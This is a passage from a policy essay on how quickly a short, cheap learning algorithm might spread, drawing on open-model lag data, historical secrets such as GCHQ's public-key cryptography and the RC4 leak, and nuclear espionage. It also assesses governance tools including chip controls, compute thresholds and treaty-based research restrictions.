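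The news about o1 may have had a similar effect, but OpenAI's rivals were already close. DeepSeek had published GRPO, the algorithm it used for R1, seven months before o1. Moonshot AI announced a similar reasoning model on the same day as R1. The news may have prompted both companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, or they might have succeeded at about that time anyway. Either way, withholding the method gave OpenAI a lead of only about four months over rivals that already had strong base models.

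### How far behind open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind closed ones. It counts each open model's lag from the day a public closed model first reached the same score on an index of many benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

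Other measurements mostly show a longer delay. Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months from 2023 to October 2025. It counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed one is clearly better after allowing for uncertainty in the scores. If the open model has to score higher, the average rises to six months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April.

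Cybersecurity ability matters more here than average ability. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the best open model it tested in 2026 was four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months in its earlier tests. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a similar figure with a different open model.

Open models may be somewhat further behind closed ones than their benchmark scores indicate. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers put more effort into improving scores on public ones. Closed developers also hold back some of their best models. Even so, if the pattern of 2026 continued, a dangerous ability that first appeared in a publicly available closed model would probably reach a model with downloadable weights in less than a year.

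Downloading a model doesn't teach anyone how to build it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases, and none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Open-model developers also have a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, equivalent to running 1,000 high-end GPUs at full speed for 67 days. That is about a tenth of a speculative estimate for GPT-5, which came out less than six months before Kimi K2.5 and scored slightly higher. The short delay is strong evidence that know-how is a weak barrier for companies with thousands of chips, but we can infer little from it about groups with ten.

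### What slowed the copies

Meta published the logbook its engineers kept while training OPT-175B on 992 GPUs. Over two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones, and the team swapped out more than 100 machines. The model's error shot up several times, so the engineers went back to an earlier saved copy and continued with smaller adjustments. They had already abandoned a series of attempts with their own settings and switched to settings closer to those Nvidia and OpenAI had published.

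Two years later, Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs. In one 54-day period it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. Faulty GPUs and their memory caused roughly half of them. Yet the system spent more than 90 per cent of the time on useful training, and only three incidents needed significant manual work. Meta had evidently automated much of what its engineers had done by hand for OPT. Anyone who obtained that software would need less of the engineers' tacit knowledge.

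These records support the know-how view for today's large models, but much of the difficulty comes from running thousands of chips at once. At Llama 3's failure rate, a single GPU would be interrupted about once every six years. If Byrnes is right that one gaming card is enough, his learner would avoid most of these problems. Its training could still be unstable, but a failed attempt would waste only one card's time.

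Choosing good data and settings takes skill, whatever the hardware. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* estimates that DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from its compute as typical small developers did. A rival could make up for that advantage by renting 2.3 times as many chips. Microsoft's much larger advantage came partly from training on other models' outputs.

### Two solutions to the same problem

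Sometimes a second group finds an idea without copying it. A recent example concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three of them. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-discovered algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially, which disproves the hypothesis.

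Самойлова (2026) reports in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* that models from OpenAI and Anthropic independently disproved the exponential time hypothesis. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), credits an internal Claude model with the discovery. Anthropic says the model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's announcement. According to the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

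OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm is not a learning algorithm, and like AIXI, it matters only in principle. Nobody can use it to solve 3-SAT faster in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables or conditions, far more than any computer could store.

The episode does show that researchers can miss an algorithm for decades before two groups find it at almost the same time and others quickly simplify it. This further weakens the argument that a compact learner can't exist because somebody would have found it by now. The episode is weaker evidence that small groups could rediscover such a learner, because both companies had some of the world's strongest models, trained on much of the same mathematical literature, and were using them on famous open problems. Nobody without such a model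 had found the algorithm before them.

### AI systems that find learning algorithms

AI systems have also started to find learning algorithms. In October 2025 Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DiscoRL, a machine-discovered reinforcement-learning rule. They trained many agents in a range of games and simulated worlds. A separate neural network, the "meta-network", determined how each agent changed after each experience, replacing the usual formula written by people. The system repeatedly adjusted the meta-network so that the agents it updated would earn more reward later.

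A rule found this way using 57 Atari games did better on those games than any rule designed by people. A version trained on 103 environments also worked well on several that weren't used in its training. The larger search, on the 103 environments, took about 2,000 cores of Google's AI chips for two and a half days, but anyone can now download and use the resulting rule instead of repeating the search. The rule is a trained network, so nobody can explain it in a few sentences as they could GRPO. It can still spread as easily as a short formula because people can copy the file without understanding how the rule works.

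DiscoRL shows that a machine can find a better learning rule than people have found, if it can test many candidates and measure the results. It is not a general learner of the kind Byrnes expects, because its agents still need a great deal of experience and each learns a particular task.

Language models can also improve learning algorithms by editing code. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses Gemini models to write and select programs, had sped up part of the calculation used to train Gemini, cutting total training time by 1 per cent. In March 2026 Karpathy let an AI agent modify the training program for a small version of nanochat for about two days. It tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together, those 20 also improved a larger model's training, cutting the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80 on one machine with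 eight GPUs. Many of them corrected settings that Karpathy had chosen badly or overlooked, so they were closer to engineering than to new ideas.

If a frontier company's model found a much better learning algorithm, its rivals might soon have models capable of finding it too. Open models of similar ability might follow within a year of the first public one, and many more people could then give them the same problem. Those people would still need to ask the right question and have enough compute to test the answers, but the compute requirement might not keep many of them out if the algorithm worked on a gaming graphics card.

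## Whether a short idea can be kept secret

A group that discovered a dangerous learning algorithm might try to keep it secret, since rivals can't copy an algorithm they have never heard of. The idea could still get out if someone who knew it revealed it, or if someone else discovered it independently. Locks, guards and contracts help prevent leaks but not independent discovery.

### What makes an idea hard to protect

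In a July 2026 RAND report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues examine how AI companies might stop what they call algorithmic insights from leaking. These are ideas that can improve a model during training, after training or while it is running. The term excludes weights, datasets and anything already public, such as backpropagation.

A short insight is harder to protect than a long one, because one person can memorise a few lines of code but not a training system of tens of thousands of lines. If hundreds of engineers need the insight for their work, any of them could leak it. It may also exist in code, slides for managers and people's memories, each of which needs its own protection. Outsiders can sometimes observe an insight in the finished product. A subtle training trick may leave no trace there, but OpenAI could hardly sell a reasoning model without revealing that such models work.

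How much a thief would want the insight also depends on how well it works with other models and hardware (its transferability) and how long it stays ahead of what competitors find for themselves (its shelf life).

The learner that Byrnes expects would be small and widely useful, which would make it harder to keep secret. But fewer people might need to know how it works. Frontier training runs need large teams, and many members have to know the method, whereas five people could keep a learner to themselves if it trained on one gaming graphics card.

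Brass-Gershovich's team found no strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Experts they consulted pointed out that the transformer's attention mechanism was short enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

### Five levels of protection

The team consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately. The team lists 44 routes by which insights can leak, including hacking, bribery, compromised suppliers, former employees and staff who talk too freely. The experts worried most about leaks through people. They also thought that ordinary carelessness, such as exposed passwords, would let even amateurs in.

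The report describes five levels of protection, each meant for a stronger attacker.

| Level | Attacker | Examples of added measures | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with a few days and $1,000 | Basic computer security | Very small |
| 2 | One professional with a few weeks and $10,000 | Sharing sensitive work only with teams that need it | Small |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or a disloyal employee | Formal compartments, monitoring of staff, no personal devices | Noticeable |
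| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, $10 million and a state's help | Isolated networks, shielded rooms, limits on travel and remote work | Changes how the organisation works |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with years and up to $1 billion | Government-style vetting, no remote work, living quarters on site | Severe |

Even at level 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that a company could *plausibly claim* to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. But they also conclude that every level brings a meaningful improvement. Security can help even if valuable ideas can be hard to defend, as they found, because most people who might want a secret don't have a spy agency's resources, and the first two levels cost little.

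The levels rest on expert judgement because nobody has tested them in practice. Most participants worked in security. Only one listed AI research as an area of expertise, and only one listed AI safety, so the group was probably better at judging security measures than the harm those measures would do to research. Participants from traditional cybersecurity were more sceptical of shielded rooms than those from intelligence agencies. Participants mostly agreed that strict measures would be expensive but disagreed about whether the secrets were worth the expense.

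The report mainly recommends compartmentalisation, which limits how much each person knows. This works well for a training system with a thousand files, because a company can divide the files among teams. An idea that fits on one page is much harder to divide, so the company can do little except limit how many people see it.

### A stolen idea and a stolen model

A thief can use stolen weights at once, but copying them can be slow. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would take nearly two days to copy at ten megabytes a second, which gives a company time to notice. A company can also keep weights on a few guarded servers, but its researchers can't work without knowing the ideas and seeing them on their screens.

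A stolen idea is worth more in the long run to a thief who can use it, because it can improve every later model the thief builds. Brass-Gershovich's team gives the example of training language models on human ratings of their answers. A rival that had learned this technique before its publication would not have gained a model to run, but could have improved every language model it trained afterward. It would still have needed chips, data and engineers. A thief without them might have to sell the idea to someone who had them.

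*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of spying on the atomic bomb project, similarly argues that stolen abstract ideas will matter most if AI progress comes from a few key insights, and least if it comes from applying known methods on a larger scale. With today's methods, a small criminal group would much rather have a model's weights than the ideas behind it. If a learner needed only a few graphics cards, the idea would be nearly as useful as a finished model and far easier to steal, so guarding only the weights would protect very little.

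### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, cryptographers assumed that two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange coded messages. James Ellis of the British intelligence agency GCHQ thought so too until he came across a proposal in a wartime telephone company report. The person receiving a call would add noise to the line and subtract it at his end. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, even though the caller and receiver shared no key.

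In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls wondering in bed one night whether written messages could work the same way. He proved within minutes that it was possible in principle, and wrote up the proof in January 1970. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973, and Malcolm Williamson began to develop others soon afterwards.

The simplest of Williamson's schemes needs only a few lines of arithmetic, and Ellis remembered it as the sort of idea that is "obvious once some-one else has thought of it". Two people publicly agree on the numbers 5 and 23. One secretly chooses 6, divides 5^6 by 23 and sends the remainder, which is 8. The other secretly chooses 15, does the same with 5^15 and sends 19. The first person then raises 19 to the power of 6, and the second raises 8 to the power of 15. When they divide by 23, both get a remainder of 2, which becomes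 their shared key. An eavesdropper sees 5, 23, 8 and 19 but neither secret number. With numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody at the time could have calculated the secret numbers from the public ones.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the same scheme in 1976, and three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a more general version of Cocks's method, now called RSA, in April 1977. GCHQ had been ahead by about six years on the basic idea and by less than three and a half on Cocks's method. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, Diffie and Hellman hadn't known about the British work, which GCHQ disclosed only in 1997, two decades after anyone could read the same mathematics in a journal.

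GCHQ also missed some uses of its discovery. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* argues that the British didn't think of digital signatures, which let a reader check who wrote a message, or see that the discovery could help manage keys. The second claim is doubtful, since Ellis says his story began with the armed forces' trouble with keys. But outsiders did invent digital signatures, as well as a family of ciphers that GCHQ had not anticipated.

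The case suggests that a short idea can be kept secret long enough to matter, since a lead of three to six years is a long time in AI. However, few people outside governments were working on cryptography in 1970. A company hiding a learning algorithm today would have far more competitors, some with AI systems that can search for algorithms.

### The cipher that leaked

Ron Rivest designed the cipher RC4 in 1987, and the company RSA Data Security sold it but kept the method secret. On 9 September 1994, somebody anonymously posted the code to the Cypherpunks mailing list. According to a magazine article that Rochkind (1994) shared in *cypherpunks mentioned in Z Magazine*, the code spread around the internet within hours, and the company didn't know whom to sue. Five days after the first post, Sterndark (1994) passed the code on to several newsgroups in *RC4 Algorithm revealed*. The whole post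 was 263 lines long.

Sterndark thought somebody had reverse-engineered the RC4 cipher. King (1994), in *RSA Data Security Says Exposed Code Poses No Threat*, wrote that somebody had apparently broken a nondisclosure agreement. Both were possible, because Apple, Lotus and Microsoft had built RC4 into popular programs, and anyone who owned one had a working, machine-readable copy. RC4 stayed secret for seven years despite this exposure, and a learning algorithm that stayed on one company's computers would be less exposed.

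The leak didn't immediately endanger users, because each user's messages also depended on a separate key. King reported that it might even help the company, since some customers had suspected a trapdoor in the code. But outsiders could now look for accidental flaws too. A year later, Roos (1995) showed in *A Class of Weak Keys in the RC4 Stream Cipher* that for at least one key in 256, the first byte of the cipher's output revealed information about the key. OpenSSLWiki's *RC4* links this finding to the later failure of WEP, a security standard for wireless networks. The people who discovered a learning algorithm could likewise overlook a dangerous flaw that outsiders would have noticed.

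### Physicists who stopped publishing

In early 1939, physicists learned that splitting a uranium atom might release enough neutrons to split others. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing so that the Nazis wouldn't learn how to make a bomb. His effort failed at first because Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its neutron measurements that April. Asking scientists not to publish does little good if one capable group publishes anyway.

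Szilard had more success in 1940. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many, and Enrico Fermi's measurements suggested that graphite would work. Fermi thought secrecy was absurd but agreed not to publish. In Germany, Walther Bothe made a faulty measurement and concluded that graphite wouldn't work, so the German project turned to heavy water, which was much harder to get. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, tells this story in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series, and argues that the mistake doomed the German bomb.

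That is probably too strong. Another German physicist soon suggested that impurities had spoiled Bothe's graphite, and army officials thought that purer graphite would cost too much. But Fermi's silence deprived the Germans of a measurement to check theirs against, so a single result can be worth hiding even if everyone knows the general idea.

A halt in publication can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. If a company's researchers all stopped publishing on one unfashionable topic, its rivals might conclude that the company was working on it in secret.

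### What a description of a bomb was worth

In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California began testing whether a country without access to secrets could design a nuclear weapon. It gave the task to two recent physics PhDs with no experience of weapons work, and a third joined later. They could use only public sources, and they could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that nobody's facial expression could give them a hint. By 1967 they had a plutonium design that, according to a Livermore weapons designer, would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

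National Security Archive (2025) published newly declassified records of the Nth Country Experiment. The physicists knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the original designers had not known. The laboratory estimated that they were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. But they had no plutonium. They estimated in their report that a reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff. Anyone who tried to build their design would have needed these facilities and staff, and obtaining plutonium or enriched uranium is still the main barrier to building a bomb.

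The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue that even a good description leaves out a great deal. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed account of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists tried to copy it, with Stalin's full support, and still took four years. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the Soviet project's scientific leader asked for 70 people and ended up needing many times that number. Britain took five years, although some of its scientists had helped design the original. The British scientists knew what the parts should look like, but not how to make a crucible that wouldn't react with molten plutonium. They also didn't know how to keep explosive castings from shrinking unevenly, and eventually filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

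Both countries also had to produce plutonium, so missing know-how explains only part of this delay. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* cites the historian David Holloway's estimate that the Soviet Union would have needed until 1951 or 1952 to build a bomb without spies, which would mean the stolen information saved two or three years. The historian Michael Gordin doubts that it saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked everything they received, but he thinks it spared them a lot of uncertainty.

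However, almost every country's first nuclear test seems to have worked, which MacKenzie admits is awkward for the view that bomb design depends heavily on personal experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly.

Bomb makers had to cast explosives and handle plutonium, so learning by trial and error was slow and dangerous. If a learning algorithm needed 10,000 GPUs, the chips would be a barrier much like plutonium. Byrnes's learner would have no such barrier, and people could easily try again after a failed attempt, so its discoverers would have to rely much more on secrecy.

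### Secrecy at AI companies

Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for locking down AI research. He estimated that American companies' algorithmic secrets could soon be as useful as a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger, and predicted that the most important ones would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. By his account, thousands of people had access to the companies' secrets, almost none of them had been through background checks, and researchers talked about their work at parties.

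He still thought the secrets could be protected, because only dozens of people need to know the details of any one breakthrough. The atomic bomb project, where fewer than one in a thousand employees spied for the Soviet Union, suggests how much this could help. At a rate of exactly one in a thousand, a random group of 2,000 people would have an 86 per cent chance of including a spy, and a group of 50 would have a 5 per cent chance. The real risk for the small group would be higher, since spies were more common among senior staff.

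Aschenbrenner also pointed to trading firms, some of which keep secrets that an employee could explain to a competitor in an hour. The example is useful but imperfect, because a trading strategy stops making money once everyone uses it, which gives a thief a reason to keep it quiet. Someone who leaks a learning algorithm may want the whole world to have it, as the person who posted RC4 apparently did, and many programmers believe in open software.

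Companies took some of the precautions he wanted. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was delaying strategically important papers on generative AI by six months, and that OpenAI was restricting sensitive projects to staff cleared for each one. But that summer Meta hired leading researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, reportedly with some offers above $100 million. A company can stop departing researchers from taking files, but they still remember what they learned, and California generally doesn't let employers forbid staff from joining a competitor.

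Courts are slow, and they can deal with stolen files more easily than with ideas an employee remembers. Between 2022 and 2023 a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, used ordinary software on his work laptop to copy confidential files about the company's AI computing systems, and Google didn't notice at the time. Prosecutors charged him in 2024, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had taken trade secrets before a planned move to OpenAI. Such cases may deter others, but a court can't undo the spread of an idea once a competitor has learned it.

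Aschenbrenner expected open models to fall far behind if companies kept their secrets. In 2026 the best open models were only months behind the public frontier. The secrets may have leaked, as he had feared. The companies making open models may also have found the same ideas themselves or learned from closed models' outputs. Outsiders can't easily tell which of these mattered most.

### When publication helps defenders

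Many researchers would object that openness makes the world safer, as it often does in computer security. When someone reveals a flaw in a program, its maker can usually send every user a fix within weeks. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway, so publishing it helps defenders much more than attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that AI researchers borrowed this reasoning without checking whether it applied to their field.

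Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. For example, criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate the head of a company over the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognise one another by voice, which no software update can fix. Programs that detect fakes may help, but attackers can train their own systems to get past them. Shevlane and Dafoe set aside the other benefits of publishing, which may still outweigh the harm.

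Publication helps an attacker most if the attacker is skilled enough to use an idea but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone". It is fairly narrow for most research, but it widens if only a few brilliant people could have made the discovery, and widens further if applying it takes little skill. If a learning algorithm were hard to discover but easy to run, publishing it would help almost everyone who wanted to misuse it.

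Defenders could also use the learner to find software flaws or design vaccines, but they would need time to install the fixes and make the vaccines. They could get much of the benefit if the discoverers gave them the algorithm privately first. Shevlane and Dafoe mention this kind of limited sharing, but it increases the number of people who might leak the algorithm.

Researchers often say that publishing makes no difference because somebody else soon will. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should instead ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. This is good advice for a group who could all hold back together, but it helps a single company less if its competitors have already decided to publish. Szilard faced the same problem with other physicists in 1939.

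### What secrecy costs

Strict security slows research. Aschenbrenner accepts this but says working at 90 per cent of full speed is better than having every advance stolen. A company slowed by 10 per cent loses about five weeks of progress a year, so security helps it stay ahead if competitors are delayed by more than that. But only the company is slowed down, while the rest of the country shares the benefit, so each company will probably adopt too little security on its own.

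The effect of secrecy on safety research is harder to measure. If only a few people may see how a system works, fewer can notice that it has learned something dangerous. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* warns that secrecy could make AI systems harder to understand just when safety depends on understanding them. Strict vetting can also drive away valuable people. The United States deported the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen after unproven accusations of spying, and he went on to build missiles for China.

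Secrecy also concentrates power, because the few who know about a discovery decide what to do with it and outsiders can't check their reasons. Shevlane and Dafoe note that open research lets outsiders see some of what laboratories are doing and hold them to account. That oversight matters a great deal if the secret is a cheap way to build superhuman AI. The historian Alex Wellerstein found in his work on nuclear secrecy that secrecy controls tend to outlast the reasons for them.

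On the other hand, a company with a comfortable lead has time to work on safety. In one mathematical model of a technology race, competitors take the most risks when they are close together and hostile, so a leak that narrows the gap is dangerous even to people who don't care who wins. In a later model, a competitor who is far behind may take greater risks because it has no other hope of catching up. Hostility makes the race more dangerous in both models, and spying is likely to increase it.

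### How long the secret might last

Secrecy delays competitors least when they are already close to finding the idea. OpenAI withheld the method behind o1, but DeepSeek matched much of its performance in four months. If the first general learner came from a popular line of research and its discoverers showed what it could do, a delay of a few months to a year seems realistic, even without leaks.

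A small group with an unfashionable idea might keep it secret for longer. GCHQ's lead of three to six years and RC4's seven years show that people can keep a short secret that long. Other secrets may never have come out, so the known cases could make secrecy look less effective than it is. But AI systems are making it easier to rediscover algorithms, and the most capable spy agencies would try much harder to steal a route to superhuman AI than a commercial cipher. If the group stays very small and says nothing, one to three years is a reasonable guess for how long the secret would last, and ten years would take a lot of luck.

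The group would also have to avoid attracting attention. GCHQ could keep quiet because it had no product to sell. A company that wanted to make money from a new learning algorithm would have to release something built with it, and competitors would then know what was possible and start looking for the method.

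## What governments can restrict: chips, models, research and publication

One small group could probably keep a learning algorithm secret for a few years at most, so a government that wanted to stop it from spreading would need other tools. It could restrict the chips that train models, the finished models, research into better algorithms, or the publication of results. How well each restriction would work depends on the algorithm. It could be short and need little compute to run, as Byrnes expects; it could be short but need an enormous amount of compute, as the scaling view suggests; or it could be a long recipe that only an experienced team can put together.

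### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or skilled people. A large training run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Data centres like those OpenAI used for GPT-4 probably draw more than 100 megawatts, and only about 140 of that size existed in 2023. A chip's owner can keep other people from using it, whereas anyone who has downloaded a paper can copy it for almost nothing. Inspectors can also count chips and look up their speed to estimate how large a model a cluster could train.

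Very few companies can make the chips. Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. Controls could also leave nearly all other computing unaffected. Sastry and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 was a high-end AI chip for data centres.

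AI chips have been compared to the uranium and enrichment plants that governments monitor to control nuclear weapons. The comparison is useful but has a serious weakness, because the compute needed for a given AI capability falls from year to year, while physics fixes the minimum amount of uranium needed for a bomb. Chip controls also give the countries they exclude a reason to build their own chip industries, which could make the supply harder to monitor later.

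Governments may not want to keep the controls, either. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a better chip than the H100, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

### Compute thresholds and how they erode

Several laws place extra requirements on models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold at 10^26. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same threshold for its reporting requirements, and 10^23 for models trained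 mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

These thresholds create duties for developers but don't forbid anyone to train a model. They are also far too high to cover a learner that needs little compute. Byrnes's estimate of 2 × 10^22 FLOP is 500 times below the European threshold and 5,000 times below the Californian one. European officials can also designate a sufficiently capable model below their threshold, but they would first have to know that it exists.

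The 10^26 threshold may already be too high, even for frontier developers. California requires developers to publish a report on each new model above it, but according to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below it.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett describes two problems that better algorithms create for compute thresholds. The first is that developers can train a dangerous model on a monitored cluster without exceeding the limit, which governments can fix by lowering the limit. The second is harder to fix, because a dangerous model may eventually need so little compute that people can train it on clusters too small to monitor.

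Distributed training could make restrictions on compute harder to enforce, even if a training run still needs a lot of it. It divides one run among many small clusters connected over the internet, so that no single cluster looks suspicious. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for the traffic such a run would produce, though he thinks a skilled group might disguise it.

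He also sorts these developments by how easily governments could reverse them. They could repair a monitoring system that somebody had learned to cheat, and they might, with difficulty, recover chips that had spread too widely. But he thinks algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make people forget a better method. He therefore wants governments to act before they are sure they need to. They could require chips to report their location, keep the supply chain concentrated, and encourage small buyers to rent chips in large data centres rather than own them. He admits that nobody knows where the point of no return is, so governments could pay for these measures and still be too late, or never need them.

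Sastry and colleagues point out that thresholds can stay useful at the frontier even as older capabilities get cheaper, because governments can still supervise the few developers with data centres large enough to train the best models.

### What inspectors would learn

Two countries that agreed on a threshold would also have to check on each other. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) compares this with the 1963 negotiations over nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union offered three, because inspections were also an opportunity to spy. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests.

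Data centre records could create the same difficulty. Records detailed enough to rule out a secret training run might also reveal military work, a company's best methods, or how quickly the country could mobilise its chips. A country that feared this would hand over less, and its rival would then have more doubts and ask for more. Daley thinks better AI could make the problem worse, because it would help inspectors detect cheating but also draw other conclusions from the same records. He recommends designing records that show whether a country is complying and as little else as possible. He doesn't claim that this is possible against a capable intelligence service.

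All this assumes that the prohibited activity produces records. A country might also comply with the agreed limit and still, by using a better algorithm, train a model that could do what the limit was meant to prevent.

### Keeping models from terrorists

The best-known proposal for limiting the spread of AI models is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. Under it, the major powers would keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, as they have tried to do with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

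Their plan has three parts. First, governments would license sales of high-end chips, require owners to report every resale or move, and send inspectors to check the chips' locations against the records. New firmware could make a chip report its location by exchanging signals with computers at known places. Since no signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, a reply within two milliseconds would prove that the chip was within 300 kilometres of the computer. That is often enough to identify the country. A chip that had crossed a forbidden border could then switch itself off.

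Second, companies would protect their weights and research from theft. Third, they would train models to refuse dangerous requests and would screen users, much as firms that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a known pathogen.

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence between the major powers. They expect a country to sabotage any rival project that seems about to give its owner overwhelming power, first by hacking and if necessary by attacking data centres. They think fear of such sabotage would discourage everyone from trying. But the threat would do little to deter a small group that nobody knew about, because a few graphics cards in an office are a much less obvious target than a large data centre.

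They justify the emphasis on chips by citing a correlation of more than 95 per cent between training compute and performance on standard tests. That is good evidence about today's models, but it can't rule out the different kind of algorithm that Byrnes expects.

Protecting a model's weights matters most when training is expensive, because one theft could then undo years of chip controls. It would matter much less if a group could cheaply train its own model.

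Weights are also very hard to get back. Barnett notes that developers store many copies during ordinary training, and that nobody has found a way to prove to a rival government that every copy has been deleted. He therefore thinks preventing a dangerous model from being trained would be much easier than containing it afterwards. Several of the best downloadable models come from Chinese companies, so limits on releasing weights would do little unless China took part.

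### An agreement to restrict research

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues go much further. Like Barnett, they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to developing more capable general AI, possibly for decades.

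The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban would have made it illegal to train DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models.

A group running 16 H100s at full speed would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so today the limit on hardware largely enforces the limit on training. But Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. To keep the same protection, the largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink from 16 chips to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. After three years, even a single H100 would exceed the limit. They doubt that anyone could monitor ordinary consumer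 computers and think it would be wrong to try.

This is why the proposed treaty would also restrict research. It would cover work on distributed training, better AI chips, and ways to make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. An international body would decide which of this work to forbid and which to allow under supervision. Countries would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the forbidden work. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing diseases or driving cars, would remain legal.

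The treaty could also cover brain-inspired AI if it began to look promising. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that alternatives to today's methods would probably need much less compute, and that their agreement would fail if one succeeded. Byrnes's estimate shows why. Sixteen H100s could perform 2 × 10^22 operations in about two weeks. The treaty would require approval for such a run, but inspectors wouldn't detect it. Only restrictions on research would offer real protection, and they would have to work before anyone found the algorithm.

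### How governments might check on research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance or make violations less likely. Most are familiar from other fields.

He has most confidence in spies and whistleblowers to expose secret projects. The American financial regulator pays people who report violations 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could copy this and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Inspectors might also visit suspicious sites at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets a member demand such a visit, and the other country has no right to refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

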